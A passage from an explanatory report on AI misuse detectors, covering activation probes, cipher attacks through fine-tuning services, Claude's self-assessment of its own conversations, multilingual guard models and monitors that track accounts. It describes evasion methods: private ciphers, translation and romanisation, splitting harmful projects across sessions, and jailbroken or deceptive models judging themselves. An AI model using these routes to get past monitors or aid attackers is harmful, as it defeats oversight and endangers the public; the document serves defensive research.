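| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
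| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% |

The percentages for long attacks appear to be based on about 231 prompts, so the selected probe missed about seven of them. The linear probe with the highest moving average seems to catch attacks well, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Another solution is to train on long prompts directly. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much because the activations for million-token prompts do not fit in the chips' memory. Google also had an automated search system, AlphaEvolve, write and test about 2,500 probe designs. The researchers examined two of these designs, and both also relied on high-scoring tokens instead of an overall average.

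No design was best on every test. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The false-positive rate of 0.7% is also too high for a probe to block prompts on its own, because it would flag about 70,000 harmless conversations a day on the hypothetical service.

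Google therefore tested the probe in combination with a prompted language model. The system accepts a prompt when the probe's score is very low and flags it when the score is very high. It sends only the prompts with scores in between to the language model. Anthropic's production system, by contrast, runs a second check on every exchange that its probe scores as suspicious.

To compare the options, the researchers combined the error rates into one weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending roughly 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector could reach alone. Flash handles unusual prompts better, while the probe corrects some of Flash's mistakes on clear-cut ones.

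The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers used the test results to trace the best trade-off between cost and error, and most of the error bars overlap. The paper says that one of its probes beat all the language models on its own, but its results table lists a weighted error of 2.50% for that probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cost saving is so large that such differences hardly affect it.

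### Private ciphers on fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. A malicious customer can teach the model a private cipher, then use it to send requests and receive answers that the company's decoders don't recognise. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested how well different monitors detect this.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's openly available model, that together understood seven ciphers. Five of the ciphers replace letters with other symbols, so the text is visibly encoded. The other two hide a message inside ordinary-looking sentences. The monitors were OpenAI's moderation service, a separate Claude model, the fine-tuned model itself, and a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt.

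| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught, five visible ciphers | Harmful prompts caught, two hidden ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| Separate Claude model | 100% | 45.8% and 80.7% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 99.7–99.9% | 87.4% and 88.5% |
| Activation probe | 96.8–100% | 99.3% and 100% |

The researchers had told both language models to reject encrypted messages, so the separate Claude model could catch the visible ciphers by detecting that the text was encoded, without decoding it. It did much worse when the sentences looked normal. The probe was trained on four of the seven ciphers and caught between 96.8% and 99.5% of prompts in the other three, one of which belonged to a cipher family that was not in its training data.

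These results support the idea that a model's activations can reveal what an outside reader misses. But every enciphered prompt in the test was harmful, so a probe that had only learned to recognise text in a private cipher would have scored just as well as one that recognised harm. Such a probe might be good enough for most fine-tuning services, since few honest customers need a secret code. However, it could also flag customers who use a private notation for legitimate reasons, and the test had no harmless enciphered prompts to measure how often that happens.

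A probe trained only on plain text generalised poorly to ciphers, but adding a single family of ciphers to its training data improved it dramatically. A probe can therefore fail on disguised text even when the model understands it, so a company has to include disguised examples when it trains one. The study did not test attackers who knew about the probe and tried to defeat it.

### Asking the model after it has replied

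A probe gives a number with no explanation, and it detects only the kind of harm that its training labels describe. A language model can be asked about other kinds of harm and can explain its answer. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues combined the two approaches. They added a question to the end of each prompt, asking whether it contained harmful biological information, and ran a probe on the activations at that point. This method did about as well as their best ordinary probe but used more computing.

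Anthropic now has Claude assess its own conversations in writing. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also explains in one sentence what led to the assessment.

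In Pramod and colleagues' experiments, an agent monitor's flag on a refused request counted as an error. Recording the request and the refusal separately avoids this problem and lets a reviewer see that somebody made a harmful request and the model refused it.

The method needs little computing because the software reuses the model's stored calculations on the conversation, so Claude doesn't have to process it again. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), has a sensational headline, but its main results match Anthropic's. It puts the extra computing at less than 2%, and says that the assessment is invisible to the user and does not become part of the later conversation.

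According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude for this in two steps. First, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs, to improve Claude on six criteria, including whether it spotted a violation, chose the right category and gave a priority close to Mythos Preview's.

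Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labelled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of high-priority conversations. In a comparison of four model sizes reported by 凤凰网, recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

Claude could also recognise kinds of misuse that its assessment training had left out. When Anthropic removed every example of cyberattacks or financial fraud from that training, recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% or higher. This is an advantage over a probe with fixed labels, because nobody can list every form of misuse in advance.

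### Measuring one classifier against another

The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, so the true recall could be higher or lower. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 90% of real misuse. Self-assessment would then catch 78% of that 90%, or about 70% of the total, plus any cases it found that the stronger classifier missed. Those extra cases would not raise the 78% figure, and they would count as false positives if the stronger classifier had marked them as harmless.

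Shared blind spots are harder to detect. Claude learned to assess conversations from a stronger Claude model, and 凤凰网 notes that it will miss whatever that model missed. If the reference used to measure recall has the same gap, all three will classify a harmful conversation as harmless, and the error will not lower the measured recall. Checking for this requires a sample of conversations that people have labelled independently.

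Anthropic's results from using the method are better evidence of its value. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes one API customer whose traffic included more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September the method led Anthropic to a group that was automating romance scams with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. These cases don't show how much misuse the method still misses.

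### Why the assessments go to reviewers

A 1% false-positive rate, or about 100,000 mistaken flags a day on the hypothetical service, would be far too high for a filter. Self-assessment is more practical for finding cases to review, because reviewers can use the priority scores to decide where to start. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-priority flags in one day.

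The assessment also suits review better than blocking, because Claude writes it after the reply. To block harmful answers, a company would have to hold back every reply until its assessment was ready. Otherwise, the user could read the answer first.

Anthropic nevertheless tested self-assessment as a real-time block, and it performed poorly, reducing the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to attackers being able to see which messages are blocked and keep changing the wording until one gets through. A silent assessment gives them no such signal, at least until the company acts against the account.

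### A jailbroken model as its own judge

After a successful jailbreak, self-assessment relies on a model that has already been persuaded to cooperate to report whether anything was wrong. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. A small moderation model may understand less, but it has not been subjected to the attacker's role-play or false claims of authority throughout the conversation.

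The argument for self-assessment is that answering a request and judging it are different tasks, so a model can fail at one and still do well at the other. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large often answered prompts that they themselves classed as harmful. This only partly supports the argument, because the models classified each prompt in a separate call. In self-assessment, the model still has the jailbreak and its own harmful answer in its context.

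The cipher study comes closer to testing the objection, because an attacker had fine-tuned the model that acted as judge. That model still caught 87–89% of the prompts in the two hidden ciphers, more than the independent Claude model, which had not learned to read them. In that test, being able to read the text mattered more than independence. But the fine-tuning had taught the model to answer harmful questions, not to give false verdicts. The researchers point out that an attacker could also choose training examples that undermine the model's judgement.

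Anthropic's blocking test is the strongest evidence for the objection. Many attacks obtained harmful help without receiving a harmful verdict, so attackers can find jailbreaks that mislead the assessment if they are able to search for them. Keeping the verdict secret makes the search harder, but it doesn't protect against a jailbreak that happens to mislead the model on the first attempt, or against an attacker who practises on a similar model that reveals its verdicts.

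Outside classifiers are therefore still necessary, and O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check. Anthropic already does, and describes self-assessment as an additional layer. Probes fall between the two, because they depend on the same model, so a jailbreak may disturb the activations they read, but they do not rely on what the model writes about itself. This difference from self-assessment would matter most if a model became deceptive, a risk that 凤凰网 also raises, since a model that misleads its users could also write a misleading assessment.

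## Detecting abuse in many languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English prompts into low-resource languages and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards in English, compared with 79% after translation. The rate was below 15% in well-resourced languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies.

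That experiment tested a model's own refusals. Detectors have the same weakness because developers train most of them on examples in English or a few other languages with plenty of text.

### What has changed since 2023

Large models now refuse almost as reliably in other major languages as in English. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) gave harmful prompts to a range of open models in English and eight other languages, including Hindi, Thai and Arabic. Llama 3.1 405B responded safely to 95.9% of the English prompts and 94.0% of the others. A Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters responded safely to 97.1% of the English prompts but only 67.3% of the others.

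Jailbreaks still expose larger gaps. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that at least one of its two test models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese has a lot of written text, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the results.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that a model's internal states still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in lower-resource languages, even where the model often failed to refuse the harmful ones. This is encouraging for activation probes, but the signal was weaker in those languages, so a probe with a threshold chosen on English prompts would probably miss more harmful prompts in them.

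Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) isolated the effect of language more cleanly in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. An agent guard reads a user's request and the agent's work so far, then decides whether to allow the next action. For 1,220 labelled actions, the researchers translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left everything else in English. Any consistent change in a guard's decisions therefore had to come from the language of the request.

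Of the 19 guards tested, the most capable commercial models performed about the same in other languages as in English. Several open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked more harmless actions, with false-positive rates up to 5.0 percentage points higher. Every significant loss of recall occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest was 7.4 points, in Amharic. Testing only in English would not have revealed either problem.

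A guard can give stable verdicts across languages without understanding them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest guard in the test, gave identical verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request. It was judging the action from the rest of the record, which was all in English.

### Translating messages before checking them

The quickest way to extend an English detector to other languages is to translate each message into English first. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from researchers at Meta and two universities, tested this on toxic language in 17 languages. The best combination of translator and English classifier had a higher AUC than the best ready-made classifier applied to the original text in 13 of 16 languages. Compared with classifiers already trained on the same kind of text in the same language, translation did better in only three of seven.

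The researchers used the test results to pick the best combination for each language, which favours translation because it offers more combinations to choose from. When they used the same multilingual classifier for both methods, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation needs no new training data, but it delays the check on every non-English message. A translation model has to write out the whole text before the classifier can start, and writing text takes longer than reading it. A company could avoid some of this delay by translating only messages in languages its main detector handles poorly, but translation helped least in those languages because the translations were also worse. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adds that translation can introduce or hide toxic content, and that errors are especially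 likely in dialects and mixed-language text.

Some translators also refuse to translate harmful text. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chatbot model, refused often enough that the classifier received less translated text. Fine-tuning it for translation lowered the refusal rate in every language, but the classifier's results improved mainly in well-resourced ones. A refusal suggests that the message may be harmful, so it makes sense to pass refused messages to a more capable detector.

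*Translate, then Detect* reports AUCs and accuracies but no false-positive rates. It covers insults and hate speech, mostly on social media. Translation may preserve the meaning of a polite request for help with a weapon better than it preserves the meaning of slang.

### Training on translated examples

A company can instead translate the training examples and fine-tune a guard model on them. The company pays for translation only once, and checking a message takes no longer than before. PolyGuard, one of the largest efforts of this kind, was trained on 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, some from real multilingual conversations and the rest translated.

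Joshi and colleagues tried to make translated examples less American. They began with an English safety dataset and had a language model pick out examples tied to a particular culture. Another model rewrote those examples, still in English, to suit each target culture, for instance by changing names, festivals and the groups that jokes target. Several models then checked that the safety labels still applied. Finally, the team translated the examples into eight languages with Google Translate, which they chose partly because it doesn't refuse harmful material.

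To find bad translations, they translated each example back into English and had an English guard model label it again. They kept the example only if its label had not changed. This check removes translations that turn a harmful request into a harmless one, but it can't detect wording that no native speaker would use.

Their results separate the effects of these steps. The scores are F1, averaged over eight tests:

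| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| English only | 64.2% |
| Translated | 81.7% |
| Translated after cultural rewriting | 82.8% |
| The same, with added jailbreaks and quality filtering | 84.2% |

Translation accounts for most of the improvement, and cultural rewriting adds about one point. This result may understate the value of local knowledge, because the rewriting started from English examples and a fixed list of harms. A harm that exists only in one country would not appear in the English data.

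In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate part of that dataset into ten Indian languages. Their guard model had an average F1 of 0.88 on prompts in English and the languages it was trained on, and between 0.75 and 0.84 in six Indian languages it was not trained on. They also report that the model refused no safe prompts in a test of oversensitivity. However, the percentages reported with that result are consistent with a test of 449 unsafe prompts and only one safe prompt, so the result can't show how often the model refuses safe prompts.

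Another common error comes from unbalanced data. If most of the Arabic examples in a training set are harmful, a classifier can learn that Arabic script is itself a sign of harm. The developers of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) designed their multilingual training data to remove this shortcut, and tracked false positives in other languages throughout development. (Filters that count characters per token can make a similar mistake, by treating ordinary Chinese or Arabic as encoded text.)

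Tests that report only recall, the share of unsafe prompts caught, would miss false flags. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that existing guard models caught fewer unsafe prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages than in English, and introduced a new model trained to close the gap. The paper's main measure is recall.

### Learning from related languages

Translation is unreliable or unavailable for many languages, but a detector can sometimes work in a language it never trained on. Multilingual embedding models tend to turn a sentence and its translation into similar lists of numbers. A classifier trained on these numbers to recognise harmful Hindi text may therefore recognise harmful Marathi text too.

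*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) covers 100 languages with an encoder fine-tuned on safety examples translated into only 13 of them. To choose the 13, Bansal and Mishra translated the same harmful prompts into all 100 languages, averaged the numbers the encoder produced for each language, and sorted the languages into eight clusters by similarity. They then picked one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster.

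Training on a related language worked slightly better than training on an unrelated one. A version trained only on Hindi averaged an F1 of 86.3% on six languages from the Indian cluster, compared with 82.7% for a version trained on Chinese. In an East and Southeast Asian cluster, the version trained on Chinese did better by less than a point. For Sindhi, a low-resource language, training on Hindi worked about as well as training on translated Sindhi.

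The final model has about half a billion parameters and takes little compute to run. Bansal and Mishra say it is more than ten times as fast as large guard models. In 11 languages it had not trained on, its average F1 ranged from 82.6% to 86.3%, compared with 86.3% in English.

These averages are inflated because several of the six test sets contain only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on them. JailbreakBench is more informative because it matches 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar themes. If Bansal and Mishra used all 200, flagging everything would give an F1 of 66.7%. Their model scored from 68.6% in Thai to 77.9% in Galician. They give no false-positive rates, but if the model caught 90% of the harmful requests, those scores would mean it also flagged about 40% to 70% of the harmless ones.

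The test data, like the training data, was machine-translated. The same model's F1 was only 56.8% on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of naturally occurring examples. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this illustrates the gap between translated and real text.

### Writing examples in each language

Examples written directly in a language can include its idioms and local institutions and rules, but finding people or models that can write and check them is costly.

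For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 17 laws and policy documents on AI from 13 jurisdictions and extracted safety rules in the original languages. Language models then wrote requests that break each rule and closely matched requests that comply with it. Five models labelled every example, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. This produced about 51,000 examples in 13 language settings, without translation at any stage.

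The researchers also trained two guard models, called BabelGuard, on part of this data. They tested these and other detectors on plain requests, and on harder ones that hide a violation in professional language or mention a dangerous subject for a legitimate reason:

| Detector | Plain requests: caught / wrongly flagged | Harder requests: caught / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard 7B, given the rule | 99% / 6% | 97% / 19% |
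| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, given the rule | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | 83% / 13% | 57% / 5% |
| PolyGuard | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% |
| CultureGuard's model | 59% / 16% | 14% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% |

The top two detectors received the relevant rule with each request, while the others relied on what they had learned in training. Many of the rules come from AI regulation and go beyond what most guard models treat as harmful. Qwen3Guard's 4% is therefore probably due more to a different definition of harm than to trouble with the languages. On six existing multilingual benchmarks with more familiar definitions, the larger BabelGuard averaged an F1 of 0.82 and PolyGuard 0.77.

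Even the 6% false-positive rate would mean about 600,000 wrong flags a day on the hypothetical service with 10 million daily conversations. The real number would be lower because ordinary messages rarely resemble rule violations as closely as these test requests do. The paper doesn't measure how much lower.

Zhao and colleagues asked native speakers of each language to label a sample, and the speakers' labels matched the official ones 81.6% of the time on average. A score of 97% or 99% therefore means close agreement with the models that labelled the data, and somewhat looser agreement with native speakers. The method would help most in low-resource languages, but none of the 13 settings includes one. Models write poorly in many of these languages, so the method would need human writers for them.

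### Five systems in eleven languages

A detector can perform well on average across languages and still hardly work in one of them. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages and reported false positives and false negatives for each. The systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, PolyGuard, and two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters.

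The evaluation used two sets of short test messages about hate, written or checked by native-speaking experts. One set contains harmless messages that look hateful, such as a reply that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. The other contains implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or swearing. A detector that reacts mainly to particular words will tend to flag the harmless messages and miss the hateful ones.

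The three guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, so this test falls outside their intended task. Their error rates here don't predict how often they would fail on requests for help with weapons or fraud. Comparisons between languages are more informative, because the mismatch applies to every language.

The larger Qwen3Guard gave these results in six of the eleven languages. The last three columns show how well each version, and individual native speakers, separated hateful messages from harmless ones. Chance is 0.50 and perfect separation is 1. (The models' scores are AUCs. The speakers' scores average their accuracy on the two sets.)

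| Language | Harmless flagged, 8B | Implicit hate missed, 8B | Separation, 0.6B | Separation, 8B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 25.1% | 10.0% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

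The model had its lowest false-positive rate of all eleven languages on romanised Hindi (Hindi written in Latin letters), but it missed 77.1% of the implicit hate in Hindi, more than in any other language. A company that published only false-positive rates could therefore present Hindi speakers as the users it treats best.

The model's false-positive rate is low in romanised Hindi because it flags few messages of any kind. It flagged 22.9% of the hateful messages and 19.9% of the harmless ones, so a flag is almost no evidence that a message is hateful. In English it flagged 91.4% of the hateful messages and 26.2% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for Hindi would catch more hate, but the share of harmless messages flagged would rise almost as fast.

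The keyword list is the most extreme example of this pattern. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, Hindi's official script, so it matched nothing in the romanised test. Its false-positive rate was therefore 0%, but it missed all the hate speech.

Larger models helped in most languages. Average separation across the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi rose from 0.65 with the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with both the larger version and PolyGuard. With the same two models, separation rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. PolyGuard's training data covers both languages, so including a language in training does not ensure good detection. A company that upgrades its detector may therefore see a better average without any improvement for some of its users.

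In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of the harmless messages, its highest rate in any language, and missed 15.9% of the implicit hate, more than in any language except Hindi. Native speakers had little trouble with the same messages, so the Arabic test was not simply harder to understand.

The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless message was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 flagged the typical harmless message in Portuguese but not in French. A separate threshold for each language would even out such differences, but the classifier would still tell hate from harmless text only slightly better than chance in every language.

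In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers set an unusually low standard by labelling 55% of the supposedly harmless messages as hateful.

### Romanised and mixed-language text

The Hindi test had no Devanagari version for comparison, so it can't show how much of the trouble comes from the script. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for Bangla, which about 250 million people speak. Many type it in Latin letters, or mix it with English, Hindi or Urdu in the same sentence.

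Romanised text and text that mixes languages both cause trouble for detectors. Writing familiar words in Latin letters splits them into unfamiliar tokens, and people spell the same word in several ways. A detector may have been trained on each language separately but on few sentences that combine them. Neither habit is a sign of bad intent, and a rule that flags text merely for being romanised or mixed would mostly flag people writing as they normally do.

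Kabir and colleagues took 2,049 Bangla test prompts and produced a romanised and a mixed version of each. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each system labelled safe:

| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| Six general language models, average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
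| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts when the same prompts were written in Latin letters. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on them, but it missed more than half of the unsafe prompts in every form. Mixing languages had a much smaller effect. However, the mixed prompts were made by replacing individual words with translations, which doesn't follow the grammar of real mixed speech, so the small effect may not carry over to what people write.

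About 23% of the unsafe prompts are offensive remarks that ask for nothing harmful. Guard models built to detect harmful requests might reasonably let some of these through, so the miss rates overstate their failures. The change in miss rate between scripts is more reliable because each comparison uses the same prompts.

The last row shows how much targeted training can achieve. Kabir and colleagues trained BanglaShield, a small classifier with 237 million parameters, on all three forms. But its training data came from the same sources as the test. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 are shop complaints that software generated from templates, and a classifier can recognise those without learning much Bangla. The test therefore gives little idea of how often BanglaShield would flag an ordinary user.

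A detector's failure on romanised text does the most damage when the chatbot can still understand that text. The evidence on whether chatbots can is mixed. GPT-4.1 mini responded appropriately to 68.3% of the most serious prompts in Bangla script but 51.9% in Latin letters, so romanisation made it easier to misuse. Command A+, another general model, labelled 87.8% of the unsafe romanised prompts as safe but rarely gave harmful help with them, apparently because it didn't understand them. Kabir and colleagues also cite a study of Indian languages in which romanised and mixed jailbreaks succeeded less often, at least when the model had to answer in a fixed format. This protection will probably disappear as chatbots learn to read informal writing.

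### Why some language always comes last

When a test covers eleven languages, one of them will have the worst score even if the detector works equally well in all of them. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a detector had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and was tested on 100 cases per language, the best and worst measured rates would differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance alone.

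The reason is that each measured rate is slightly wrong, and comparing the best with the worst picks out the largest errors in opposite directions. For *k* languages with a true error rate *p* and *n* cases each,

expected gap ≈ *c*ₖ √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

The square root is the typical sampling error of one language's rate, here 3 points. The factor *c*ₖ is the average distance between the highest and lowest of *k* random draws, measured in units of that error. For ten languages it is about 3.08, which multiplied by 3 gives the 9.2-point gap. With twenty languages, the gap grows to about 11 points. Because of the square root, halving the gap takes four times as many cases, so 400 cases per language still leave a gap of 4.6 points.

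The bootstrap, a common statistical remedy, makes the problem worse. It repeatedly draws new samples from the test results to estimate a range for the true gap. The gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, so it can't be negative, and in Sabadin and colleagues' simulations the range never included zero, even when the true gap was zero.

They recommend shuffling the results among the languages thousands of times instead. Shuffling removes any real difference between languages, so it shows how large a gap chance alone would produce. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, so its failure in Hindi is real. The gap in false positives was 11.2 points, compared with 11.6 expected. Hindi had the fewest false positives, but that could be due to chance, which is another reason not to present it as a strength.

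The gap in missed hate that could arise by chance is so large because each language has only around 140 test messages, built from about 20 sentence templates. Messages from the same template tend to be caught or missed together, so they provide less information than 140 independent messages would.

If a detector's error rate is about 10%, a test needs roughly 200 independent cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language where the rate is 10 percentage points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per language. The test needs that many harmful cases and that many harmless ones, and that many for each type of harm a company wants to compare.

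Filters need far larger tests, because their false-positive rates have to be far below 10%. Confirming a rate under 0.05% requires 6,000 harmless prompts per language, or 60,000 for ten languages, and native speakers would have to write or check them.

A large sample doesn't help if the judge can't reliably assess answers in the language. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless multilingual examples and used a guard model to check its answers. The share of flagged answers rose most in Korean, even though the training data contained no Korean. Three other automated judges agreed too little on the Korean answers for the researchers to rely on them, so part of the increase may come from errors by the guard model rather than changes in the fine-tuned model. The paper advises companies to repeat their safety tests in every language they serve after fine-tuning, and to have a native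 speaker read a sample before trusting the results.

### Judging what a message does

Detectors also misjudge dialects of English, so more data would not solve every problem with language. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. When researchers told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, they labelled fewer tweets in African American English offensive.

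Detectors make similar errors on slurs that a group has reclaimed. In a 2021 test, four detectors cleared only about 18% to 40% of harmless messages in which people used a slur for their own group. The same detectors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data contained plenty of it.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that these false alarms and the missed abuse in other languages both occur because detectors classify messages by their form. They propose classifying messages by what the sender is doing, such as asking a child to keep a secret, demanding money or cutting someone off from friends. People do these things in every language, so a detector that recognised the acts should treat languages more equally.

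The researchers did not test this proposal. Their experiment supports only the claim that existing systems rely heavily on form. Testing the rest would require matched examples of grooming, coercion and fraud in many languages, and they know of no public dataset that has them. All three researchers disclose ties to Tuteliq, which develops detectors of this kind.

A simpler explanation for at least some of the results is that a detector can't recognise what a message does if it can't read it. The near-chance scores in romanised Hindi may mostly reflect poor reading. Sabadin and colleagues accept that their approach would still need data in each language.

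Their proposal is more convincing when the words alone don't show whether a message is abusive. Their example is a message telling a 13-year-old not to mention the chats to their mother, which could come from an adult stranger or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. To distinguish the two, a detector would need information about who sent the message and what else the two people had written to each other.

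## Tracking behaviour across conversations and accounts

A detector that judges one conversation at a time can miss attempts to get help with weapons or fraud. Someone can divide a harmful project into parts that each look harmless, ask for them in separate conversations and combine the answers elsewhere. Even if the detector interprets every part correctly, each conversation may contain too little evidence to justify flagging it.

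Models can be easier to misuse when a harmful project is split across sessions. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models on two projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, which an expert had broken into steps. When one prompt contained all the steps, 18.7% of runs produced at least half of what the project needed. This rose to 26% when the steps arrived one at a time in a single conversation, and to 37.4% when each step went to a fresh session. For some models, though, dividing the project made no meaningful difference.

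Guard models have trouble with the parts too. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote 50 difficult biology questions that leading models refuse to answer, plus others on cybersecurity. A small, unrestricted model divided each question into innocuous ones, put those to a stronger model and assembled an answer. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly. Dividing them raised this to 50.6%, compared with at most 18.7% for ordinary jailbreaks. (The questions are multiple choice, so some of the correct answers are lucky guesses.)

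Llama Guard 3 could hardly tell parts of these questions from parts of similar questions that models answer readily. Its AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Fine-tuning it on examples of the same attacks raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively. There is a limit to how much further training can help, because a student and an attacker may send the same question.

A monitor does much better when it can examine all the steps of an attack together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor built on GPT-4.1 mini. The monitor caught nearly every hacking exercise whose steps were all in one conversation, but only about 20% of those divided among several accounts.

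### Refusals and rewording

The simplest pattern in an account's history is a run of refusals or blocks. Microsoft scores how customers use its Azure OpenAI service, partly by how often its classifiers detect harmful content and how severe that content is. It also offers businesses a list of their potentially abusive users, each with an abuse score, but this works only if the business sends an identifier for each user. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a whole business can lose access if its users commit repeated violations.

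Counting flags works best when mistaken flags fall on users at random. Suppose a harmless user has 100 conversations a month, and a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations. The chance of three or more flags is then about 1 in 50,000. If the detector wrongly flags 1%, the chance is about 8%. Real mistakes are less random, because a detector that misjudges one question will probably misjudge others like it. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every day may therefore collect dozens of mistaken flags.

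A user who rewords a blocked request may be trying to get past the block, or may be following OpenAI's advice to people with legitimate requests, which is to focus on defence or prevention and leave out unnecessary detail. The changes between versions are therefore better evidence of intent than the number of attempts. A user who keeps asking for the same dangerous detail under different pretexts, instead of dropping it, is probably trying to get past the block.

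A project that is divided well may show neither pattern, because the model may have no reason to refuse any of the parts. To detect it, a monitor has to connect requests that were acceptable on their own, or track what the answers provide together.

### Remembering the most suspicious prompts

A stateful monitor carries information from one conversation to the next. The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues includes two that follow individual users.

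One method gives a classifier the user's most recent prompts, up to about 100. It works well when half of those prompts are harmful. But if the user asks many ordinary questions in between, the classifier no longer receives the earlier harmful prompts.

The other monitor keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, as scored by a guard model, however old they are. When the user sends a new prompt, a language model reads the stored ones together and judges whether the user is pursuing something harmful. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard, which has 8 billion parameters, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so connecting hints spread across prompts seems to require a fairly capable model.

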